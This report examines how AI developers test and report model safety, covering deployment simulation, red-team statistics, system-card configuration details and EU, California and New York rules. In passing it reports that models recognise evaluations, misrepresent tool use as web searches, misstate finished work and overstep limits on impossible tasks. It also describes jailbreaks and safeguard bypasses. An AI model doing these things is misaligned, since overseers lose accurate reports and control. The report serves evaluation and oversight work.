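Finally, the estimate holds only if the model does not behave better because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

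If all these conditions hold, the result is a valid upper bound on the rate of harm, but it may be far above the true rate. In the invented example with full coverage, it is 20 times the true rate. It doesn't limit the number of harmful answers, which also depends on how many people use the product.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's tests show how far a test result can be from the rate in ordinary use. Its "challenging prompts" come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it runs them without system-level safeguards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of these prompts but in only 0.11% of its answers in ChatGPT. For extremism, the challenging prompts produced no violations but the rate in ChatGPT was 4.6 per 100,000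 answers, so it would have been wrong to treat the test rate as a ceiling on the deployed rate.

The paper tests an alternative called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model labels the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share with each label is the forecast of that misbehaviour's rate after release. OpenAI also searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. After release, it applies the same labels to real conversations and compares the rates with the forecasts.

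Models seldom mistake real conversations for tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly everything from conventional evaluations.

The GPT-5.6 system card reports how closely OpenAI's simulation reproduced a known deployment. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in GPT-5.5's own conversations, then compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had actually produced. The median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content, meaning that the simulated rate was 1.2 times the real one or the reverse. For misaligned behaviour, such as misrepresenting finished work, it was 1.5. These figures do not measure how well OpenAI predicted a new model's behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

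OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error factor for real forecasts across several GPT-5 releases was 1.5, and that the largest errors were roughly ten times that. The results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers, show the spread.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Measured after release | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
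| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live product, and less came from changes in what users asked about. When the researchers removed the differences between the simulation and the product from the calculation, the largest remaining error for any behaviour was about 2.5.

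The check against production was careful, but it makes the method look slightly better than it is. OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results. The published comparison uses the later forecasts, which came too late to inform the decision to launch.

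The simulation was about as accurate overall as a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, and came closer in only 11 of 20 categories. It was more useful when behaviour changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over three releases, it also predicted the direction of changes this large for disallowed content in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

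The simulation covers the model without the other layers of protection, so when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said it expected fewer violations in production than the simulation forecast. The simulation estimates *c* for ordinary traffic, but *s* and *b* still have to be measured. For example, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. If the other safeguards blocked half of those, users would see 4.3 in 100,000, but the forecast doesn't measure what share they block.

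The main study also left out a lot of traffic: the API, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People planning serious harm may be more common in some of those groups. The attackers in the sample were writing to an older model with older safeguards, and they cannot respond to the new model's reply because the simulation stops after one turn.

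OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations, for example, has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of one million.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the damage that OpenAI wants to predict, so another model imitates the tools' responses. A simulation of OpenAI staff's coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that were seriously misaligned than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

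For GPT-6 Astra, the same kind of simulation covered 54,218 tasks and produced 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, versus 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes it less likely that Astra's lower count came only from recognizing the test, although a model can recognize a test without showing it in its reasoning.

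Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the WildChat dataset. The average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time. With public data, the method is a weak guide to any single release, but an outside researcher could apply it to several companies' models without their private data.

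### What a clean red-team result can establish

Simulation provides little evidence about rare harms and determined attackers, so developers also rely on red-teaming, and often report that testers found nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of independent trials. Kaur (2026) explains the statistics in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

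A test of 520 prompts is useful for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones. A result with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the test 59% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, testers would need about 3,000 prompts, and for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts they would need about 30,000.

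Measured block rates are uncertain in the same way. Suppose the 95% in the invented example came from a test in which the safeguards stopped 95 of 100 harmful answers. The true share they miss could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. With full coverage, the deployed rate would then be between about 0.16% and 1.13%, even if *c* were known exactly.

These calculations assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variants of one idea. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with a modest correlation within each family, they would be roughly as informative as 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit would nearly double. Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a related confusion. Anthropic once sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts and reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a refusal on four of the prompts. As Kaur points out,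 this is a rate per prompt, and readers cannot work out from it the rate per response that users would meet.

Human red-teaming trials need to be counted differently, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has carried out one trial. Anthropic's private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions without a jailbreak. Dividing three by 2,000 would put the success rate below 0.15%, but the submissions were not independent, and UK AISI's few hours of work show that this figure would have been a poor guide to what a skilled team could do.

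A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it distinguishes weak safeguards from adequate ones. Suppose a team would break weak safeguards 90% of the time and adequate ones 10% of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against adequate safeguards as against weak ones. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence as that failure about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the team would instead break adequate safeguards 85% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5, because such a team can break nearly any safeguards and its failures are mostly bad luck.

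These percentages are invented, and developers seldom publish real ones. To estimate the first, they could have the same team attack a system with a known weakness, without telling the team which system it is. If the team fails to break that system too, its failure against the new safeguards is very weak evidence that they work. The second is harder to estimate because it requires testing a system that everyone agrees is safe enough.

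The resulting limit applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried, however many trials they run. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show that the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow that comparison. Developers have records of real attacks in their own logs and could use them to check whether their red-teamers attack the way real attackers do.

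## What system cards say about the configuration tested

Readers need to know which configuration a test used before they can use its results to estimate the risk of another configuration. Most published results appear in system cards. Eight facts are usually enough to identify the configuration a result describes.

| Field | What the reader needs to know | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
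| Snapshot | Which saved copy of the weights the testers used | Crediting the released model with an earlier copy's behaviour |
| Safety training | Whether it was complete, reduced or absent | Taking a refusal for a lack of skill |
| System prompt | Whether there was one, and its wording | Applying an API result to the app |
| Classifiers | Which were on, and what happened to flagged requests | Crediting one model with another's answers |
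| Surface | App, API, coding tool or none | Assuming tools or protections that users lack |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, and any limit on time or tokens | Treating a quick answer as the model's best |
| Date | When the test ran | Missing a later change to the safeguards |
| Tester | Who ran it, for how long and with what access | Taking a brief attempt for a thorough one |

Developers can give these facts beside each result, at the start of a section, or once for the whole card. A single general statement saves space but becomes less reliable as exceptions accumulate. Labels beside each result can also be wrong. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections that were labeled Mythos instead of Fable. It also changed the effort level at which Fable 5 did best in the simulated vending business from "max" to "high". Anthropic listed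 both corrections in a changelog, but anyone who copied the mislabeled charts on the first day would have attributed the public configuration's results to the restricted one.

System cards also need to specify the configuration of the models used for comparison. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports how well models avoid overwriting a user's data while they work. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to make them careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoidance and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. OpenAI does not specify whether GPT-5.5 had the extra prompting in this comparison. If it did, only GPT-5.5 was tested with that safeguard, and Sol's training may be better than its lower score suggests.

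### The argument for publishing results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, made the most direct proposal for better reporting. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), they argued that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards and report both results. They published a summary as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They use "pre-mitigation" for a model that refuses nothing, which is roughly a helpful-only model with no filters, and "post-mitigation" for a model with safety training, filters or both.

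Their argument rests on four possible combinations of results:

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe behind an API if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

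A developer that publishes results only with safeguards or only without them leaves out information that readers need to decide how to respond to a model's risks. With only the first, readers can't tell whether a model that refuses everything is harmless or could cause a disaster if jailbroken. With only the second, they can't tell whether a model with dangerous skills is well protected or not protected at all.

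The researchers illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used a set of chemistry questions that test potentially dangerous knowledge but are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
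|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Results from Bowen and colleagues show why neither a knowledge score nor a compliance score is sufficient on its own. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on knowledge alone, and o1 looks no worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone, even though Gemini scored far lower on knowledge. Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. They chose these limits arbitrarily and did not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation. A quiz is also a weak substitute for a helpful-only test, since it measures knowledge and not the ability to guide someone through months of laboratory work.

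Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found that only OpenAI's system card for o1 came close to this standard. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons-related skills, but it did not specify how often those versions refused or report results with safeguards on. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, and said that refusals had become more frequent without giving rates. Google's cloud customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, so they could plausibly have produced a version without safeguards, for which Google had reported no results.

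Meta published only one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1. It reported no meaningful uplift but did not make clear whether safeguards were on. In cyber tests that Meta described as "without guardrails", the models kept refusing, so some safeguards evidently remained. Alibaba had published a brief test of how often its model complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they could not get versions without them.

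The proposal is weak because it allows for only two states. By its definition, Fable 5's API and claude.ai versions are both post-mitigation, although the claude.ai version did far better in self-harm conversations. Mythos 5 without classifiers also counts, because it has had safety training. A developer could therefore publish one result "before" and one "after", satisfy the proposal, and still leave a reader badly misinformed about the product. Reporting the eight fields avoids this by identifying the safeguards.

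### How the cards have changed

Anthropic has done the most to make the configuration part of its reporting, largely because it now gives two configurations of each top model separate names. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promises to state in each section which configuration was tested. Results come from the final snapshot unless a section specifies otherwise. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and names outside testers where it reports their work.

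Even with these names, the term "no safeguards" is ambiguous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1 and in another as having none. In the same part of the card, it also describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards. But Mythos 5 refused most plainly malicious coding requests even without classifiers, so these are different systems, and "no safeguards" can mean either no classifiers or no safety training.

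Anthropic kept the two names in November, but commentators may drop the distinction for convenience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls both Mythos by default and mentions Fable only where he thinks the difference matters. This is reasonable in a long review that explains the convention at the start, but a sentence quoted alone could easily mislead readers.

The software around a model can affect capability tests too. In a test described in the Mythos 5.2 system card, participants worked with the model on biology problems for up to 16 hours. Most of those given a task about viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished it without the model. Teams also had operational trouble, which Anthropic attributed partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. The test therefore measured the model and its software together, and the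 same model might have done better with more reliable tools.

OpenAI instead specifies the safeguards for each kind of test. For example, the disallowed-content tests in the GPT-5.6 card ran without system-level safeguards. For many capabilities, OpenAI published a curve of scores at different levels of reasoning effort rather than a single score, so readers can find the setting closest to their own use.

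OpenAI chose a simpler rule when it updated the models in ChatGPT a month later. For *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), it ran all the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment, because most use happens there, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. Each choice suits its purpose, but paying users also got a slider for reasoning effort, and OpenAI didn't run these safety tests at the higher settings they can choose. The models could be more or less safe at those settings. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, reasoning made Opus 4.8 easier to hijack when safeguards were off.

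The August document also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but that OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, which may fully explain the difference. Production safeguards may also have caught some bad answers in the live trial. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing which safeguards were active in each test. OpenAI said it would investigate.

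Sexual content was another exception to Sol's generally stable results. OpenAI responded by adding a system-level safeguard meant to stop graphic material from reaching users. It described the safeguard but reported results only for the model without it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, opens with a change log. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI disclosed that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline, and he praises the company for reporting this plainly. Readers should therefore check whether each refusal or jailbreak score comes from before or after the adjustment, since the model's name alone doesn't indicate which.

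Short announcements leave out more of this information than system cards do. On its page introducing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI mentions the absence of safeguards only for Sol in this comparison, so it is unclear whether Astra also ran without them. Most readers will assume it did, and that is the natural way to run such a comparison. The answer matters more for Astra than for earlier models because OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools.

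xAI has no settled style, since it split Grok 4's results by surface and divided later ones in other ways.

The table shows where developers give the facts a reader needs. Its entries for Google and Meta come from a review of 2024 models by Bowen and colleagues, which focused mainly on safeguards.

| Document | Stated with the result or section | Stated once | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
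| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card (2026) | Mythos or Fable; outside testers | Final snapshot unless noted; most tests run in-house | Which scores on known biological weapons came from a helpful-only snapshot |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 August update (2026) | Whether system-level safeguards were on | Versions in ChatGPT; lowest effort for safety, highest for capability | System prompt and test date for disallowed content |
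| xAI, Grok 4 card (2025) | API or web | Refusal policy in the system prompt; input filters | Refusal rate without the policy |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Not reviewed | Safeguards on in dangerous-capability tests | Results without safeguards; refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (2024) | Not reviewed | No statement about safeguards | Whether safeguards were on in weapons tests |

Google and Meta have both published more since. Google DeepMind now puts its full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Its report for Gemini 3 Pro includes the scenarios in which it thought the model might help someone build a weapon. This keeps the cards short, but a reader who has only the card may lack the details of a test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that the company may update such cards with new evaluations as it revises the model,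 so anyone quoting a score should note the date of the version they read.

Meta has produced a full safety and preparedness report for a newer model, Muse Spark. The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares this report with other documents and argues that outsiders should be able to trace a developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. It concludes that outsiders who can't do this have only a summary of the company's own judgement. If a report doesn't state which configuration was tested, readers can't begin to trace the reasoning because they don't know which system showed the behaviour.

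A detailed system card can still omit which configuration was tested. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with a high level of detail on biology and chemistry for Claude Opus 4, including more than ten evaluations. It rated Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and found no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. These ratings are a useful guide to how much a company tested, but ten evaluations with no snapshots listed would be harder to apply to a product than three fully labelled ones.

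### Versions tested by proxy

Developers sometimes release a model with few test results of its own and rely on tests of a closely related one. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel on each answer. OpenAI generally used GPT-5.5's safety results for both, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards required. Critics had objected when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without separate safety results for that model.

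The argument for using the proxy is that the setting does not change what the model knows or how it was trained to behave. Whether its behaviour changes depends on how the system uses the extra computation. Suppose the system writes eight independent drafts and returns the best. If each draft has a 10% chance of solving a task, the system would solve it 57% of the time, provided it can recognise a correct solution. A dangerous-capability score from the ordinary version would then seriously underestimate what the system can do.

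Choosing among several drafts could raise or lower the refusal rate. If each of eight independent drafts has a 1% chance of complying with a harmful request, a system that selects the most helpful draft would give a harmful answer 7.7% of the time. A system that selects a refusal whenever one is available would almost never do so. Real drafts from one model are not independent, so the actual changes would be smaller, but the ordinary version's scores don't show which direction they would take.

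OpenAI's exception for settings that could matter is sensible, and it probably covers the capability problem. But a developer needs some evidence about a setting before it can decide whether the setting matters. It could get that evidence with little extra testing by running both versions on a sample of each kind of test. It could then publish the differences and use the proxy wherever the results matched.

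OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra more thoroughly in October, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives that model its own sections on disallowed content, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and alignment. OpenAI also tested the August versions of GPT-5.6 separately. This was necessary because the July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so for several months "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either of two models, depending on the product.

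Safeguards can also be assessed by proxy. OpenAI gave the August models the same safeguards it had described for the July models. But it tunes its activation classifiers to each model, so only a red-team test on the August weights could establish that the safeguards work as well on the August models as on the July ones.

Anthropic uses a version of the same shortcut, and may skip its most laborious investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not advance the frontier. If a stronger model stayed below a danger threshold in the same tests, a weaker one probably would too. This inference is safer than the one about GPT-5.5 Pro because it goes from a more capable system to a less capable one. But it applies only to capability, and a less capable model may well be easier to jailbreak or hijack, as Opus 4.8 was when it was used in place of Fable 5 in coding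 tasks.

### Reasons for leaving details out

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details of a test. Knowing the exact wording of a classifier's policy would help an attacker write requests that fall just outside it. UK AISI had the policy wording, among other help, when it broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. In biology, an attacker could use a full account of where a model's plans failed to decide which steps to check with another source. Publishing test questions can also ruin a test.

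Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify secrecy and propose two levels of disclosure. The public would learn at least whether a model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and government bodies such as the AI security institutes would get the detailed methods and results. They also want those bodies to have access to models without safeguards so they can check a company's results themselves. UK AISI has since tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off.

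Threshold reporting is safe but coarse. A model that scores just above the threshold would get the same entry as one that scores far above it, and readers could not see scores rising toward the threshold across a series of models until one crossed it.

Little of this applies to the eight fields. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test used the final snapshot at maximum effort with no system prompt and no classifiers. Disclosing that a classifier was on reveals far less than disclosing how it works, and the public usually knows the classifier exists. The sensitive items are the full text of some system prompts, the classifiers' thresholds, and the details of successful attacks. A card can describe a prompt as "the deployed claude.ai prompt of 1 September" without printing it. Companies more likely omit the eight fields to save effort than to protect anyone, although some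 outside testers may ask not to be named.

### Reading one score

The September system card for Mythos 5.1 gives a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images on which human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic considers any score at or above that average notable and uses the test to help judge whether a model has reached CB-1, the level that concerns known weapons.

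| Field | What the card gives for the 0.58 |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The final one according to one passage, possibly an earlier one according to another |
| Safety training | Complete or removed, depending on the snapshot |
| System prompt | Not stated |
| Classifiers | None, going by the name Mythos and the card's description of it |
| Surface | An automated test, with no product named |
| Reasoning effort | The updated test supports different settings, but the one used is not stated |
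| Date | Before the card's publication on 1 September 2026 |
| Tester | Probably Anthropic, with questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |

It is unclear which snapshot took the virology test because two statements in the card conflict. In its summary of findings, Anthropic says that all the evaluations in that part of the card ran on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In its description of the methods, it says that "several scores" came from an earlier helpful-only version because refusals tended to lower scores on several kinds of test, including the automated ones for known weapons. The second statement is probably right, since it gives a reason and matches what Anthropic did for Mythos 5. But Anthropic does not identify which scores it means, so the virology test, one of the three automated tests for known weapons, could have run on either version.

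A reader can conclude that some version of this model answers difficult virology questions far better than the average expert. A different prompt, effort setting or snapshot is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The result supports Anthropic's decision to treat the model as able to help with known weapons and to apply the matching safeguards.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.01 lower than Mythos 5, which scored 0.59, but the difference is too small to show that Mythos 5.1 is worse at virology. Anthropic had recently updated the test, and the update alone moved Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these deviations meaningful.

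The 0.58 score also doesn't measure what the public can get, and the card gives no virology score for Fable 5.1. An ordinary user who asks virology questions like those in the test would often get a weaker model's answer or no answer. A vetted biologist with access to Mythos 5.1 might get answers that score close to 0.58, unless the score came from the helpful-only version and the finished model refuses some of the questions.

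Comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's would require still more information. OpenAI also uses virology questions from SecureBio. Its set has 350 questions, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum effort. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards for details of its version. Until someone has checked that the questions, scoring and effort match, a higher score for one company's model is not evidence that the model is more dangerous.

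The missing snapshot matters more for another result in the same group. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just over the 0.80 threshold for a notable result. A small difference between the helpful-only snapshot and the final model could put the final model below that threshold. The result did not affect whether Anthropic applied its biology safeguards, because it had already decided to apply them. But the same omission could determine the decision of a developer considering for the first time whether a model needs such safeguards.

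## What laws and reporting standards ask for

None of the main rules for advanced AI models clearly requires a developer to test a model with the exact safeguards it launches with. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. Developers who follow it must give evaluators a version of the model with few safeguards, test the safeguards under attack, and report the risk both with and without them. California and New York mostly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer's obligations depend largely on what it has promised.

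### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding and places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. These developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the code's signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the Safety and Security chapter only. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not listed. If they offer such a model in the EU, they must still comply with the Act but show it in another way.

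The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models and ordering recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The safety chapter, available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "model" to allow for several configurations, including "versions with different safety and/or security mitigations". A model's risk assessment must generally cover the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count as versions of one model, so Anthropic could not assess only the public one.

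The Code requires that evaluators, whether in-house or independent, get adequate access, relevant information such as the system prompt, and enough time. Where appropriate, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. That period covers the whole evaluation, so a developer could spend most of it testing early safeguards and leave only a few days for the final ones.

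A developer can go without independent evaluators if it has searched properly and found none, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must have no known difference in safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A developer can therefore sometimes rely on its assessment of another model, but a version like GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power on each answer, would probably not qualify if its scores rose much.

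Under the Code, after a model's release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's rule that outside evaluations run with its blocking classifiers on would conflict with this requirement if the rule had no exceptions, but the Code lets developers set security conditions for such access.

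The Code also requires developers to test how well their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove them through further training. The more a developer relies on a safeguard in judging the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. But no provision explicitly requires the tested safeguards to be identical to the launched ones. A developer that had red-teamed a near-final classifier could argue that it had met the requirement. It would still have to show that its results apply outside the test, for which the Code suggests, among other methods, documenting how the test differed from real use.

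Developers report all this to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must describe the system prompt, each version on the market, and how the versions differ in safeguards and risks. It must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have elicited its full capabilities. It must also give evaluation scores across versions and settings and describe the evaluators' access. These requirements are close to the proposal by Bowen and colleagues, but better suited to a model with more than two configurations. A complete report would cover most of the eight facts that identify a configuration, although the requirements don't clearly include the date of each test.

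The public may see much less, because developers have to publish only a high-level summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the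 results, and the extent to which third parties took part.

Nothing in that list identifies the configuration tested. A developer could apparently comply by summarising its biology results without saying whether they came from a helpful-only snapshot or from the product with every filter on. The developer's framework must describe its approach to having third parties assess how well safeguards work, but the law sets no minimum for what those third parties test and gives them no right to access a version without safeguards.

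SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, because a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The law would not require a report to include Fable 5's self-harm results, which were very different with and without the claude.ai prompt.

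The law's ban on misleading statements may do more to discourage mismatches than its reporting duties. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A developer that presents a test of a heavily filtered version as evidence about an unfiltered one could break this rule, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

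The reporting duty also covers restricted versions. "Deploy" means making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation, so giving Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is a harder case, because OpenAI retrained the model and postponed its system card. OpenAI owed a report at launch only if the retraining was a substantial modification, and even then a shorter document than a system card could have met the duty.

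New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, will not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. In November, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

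New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. New York's amended text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, whereas California requires them to describe how they approach it. New York could use the words "in detail" to demand more precision about what a company tests. The transparency report must have the same contents in both states, and neither state's requirements for it mention configurations. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

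New York may also be able to fill the gap more easily, without a new law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the office that administers the existing law make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office might therefore be able to require developers to state the model snapshot and active safeguards beside each result.

### Guidance on testing safeguards and reporting results

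The most relevant guidance on safeguards is voluntary. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles, which a developer follows in order. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to check them after deployment, and justifies its conclusion. Following these steps makes a mismatch between the evaluated and deployed safeguards easier to notice, because the developer has to connect its evidence to a particular set of safeguards.

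UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. This largely excludes defences against prompt injection, since the user is usually the victim of those attacks. A developer could follow the principles for Fable 5's cyber classifier without learning that the classifier's fallback made coding agents easier to hijack.

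UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the example, red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses that estimate to model how much misuse would remain. The developer can repeat the calculation as new attacks appear, so the method suits changing safeguards better than a single pass-or-fail test before launch. However, the result is only as accurate as the estimate of attackers' effort, which is hard to transfer from one version of the safeguards to another.

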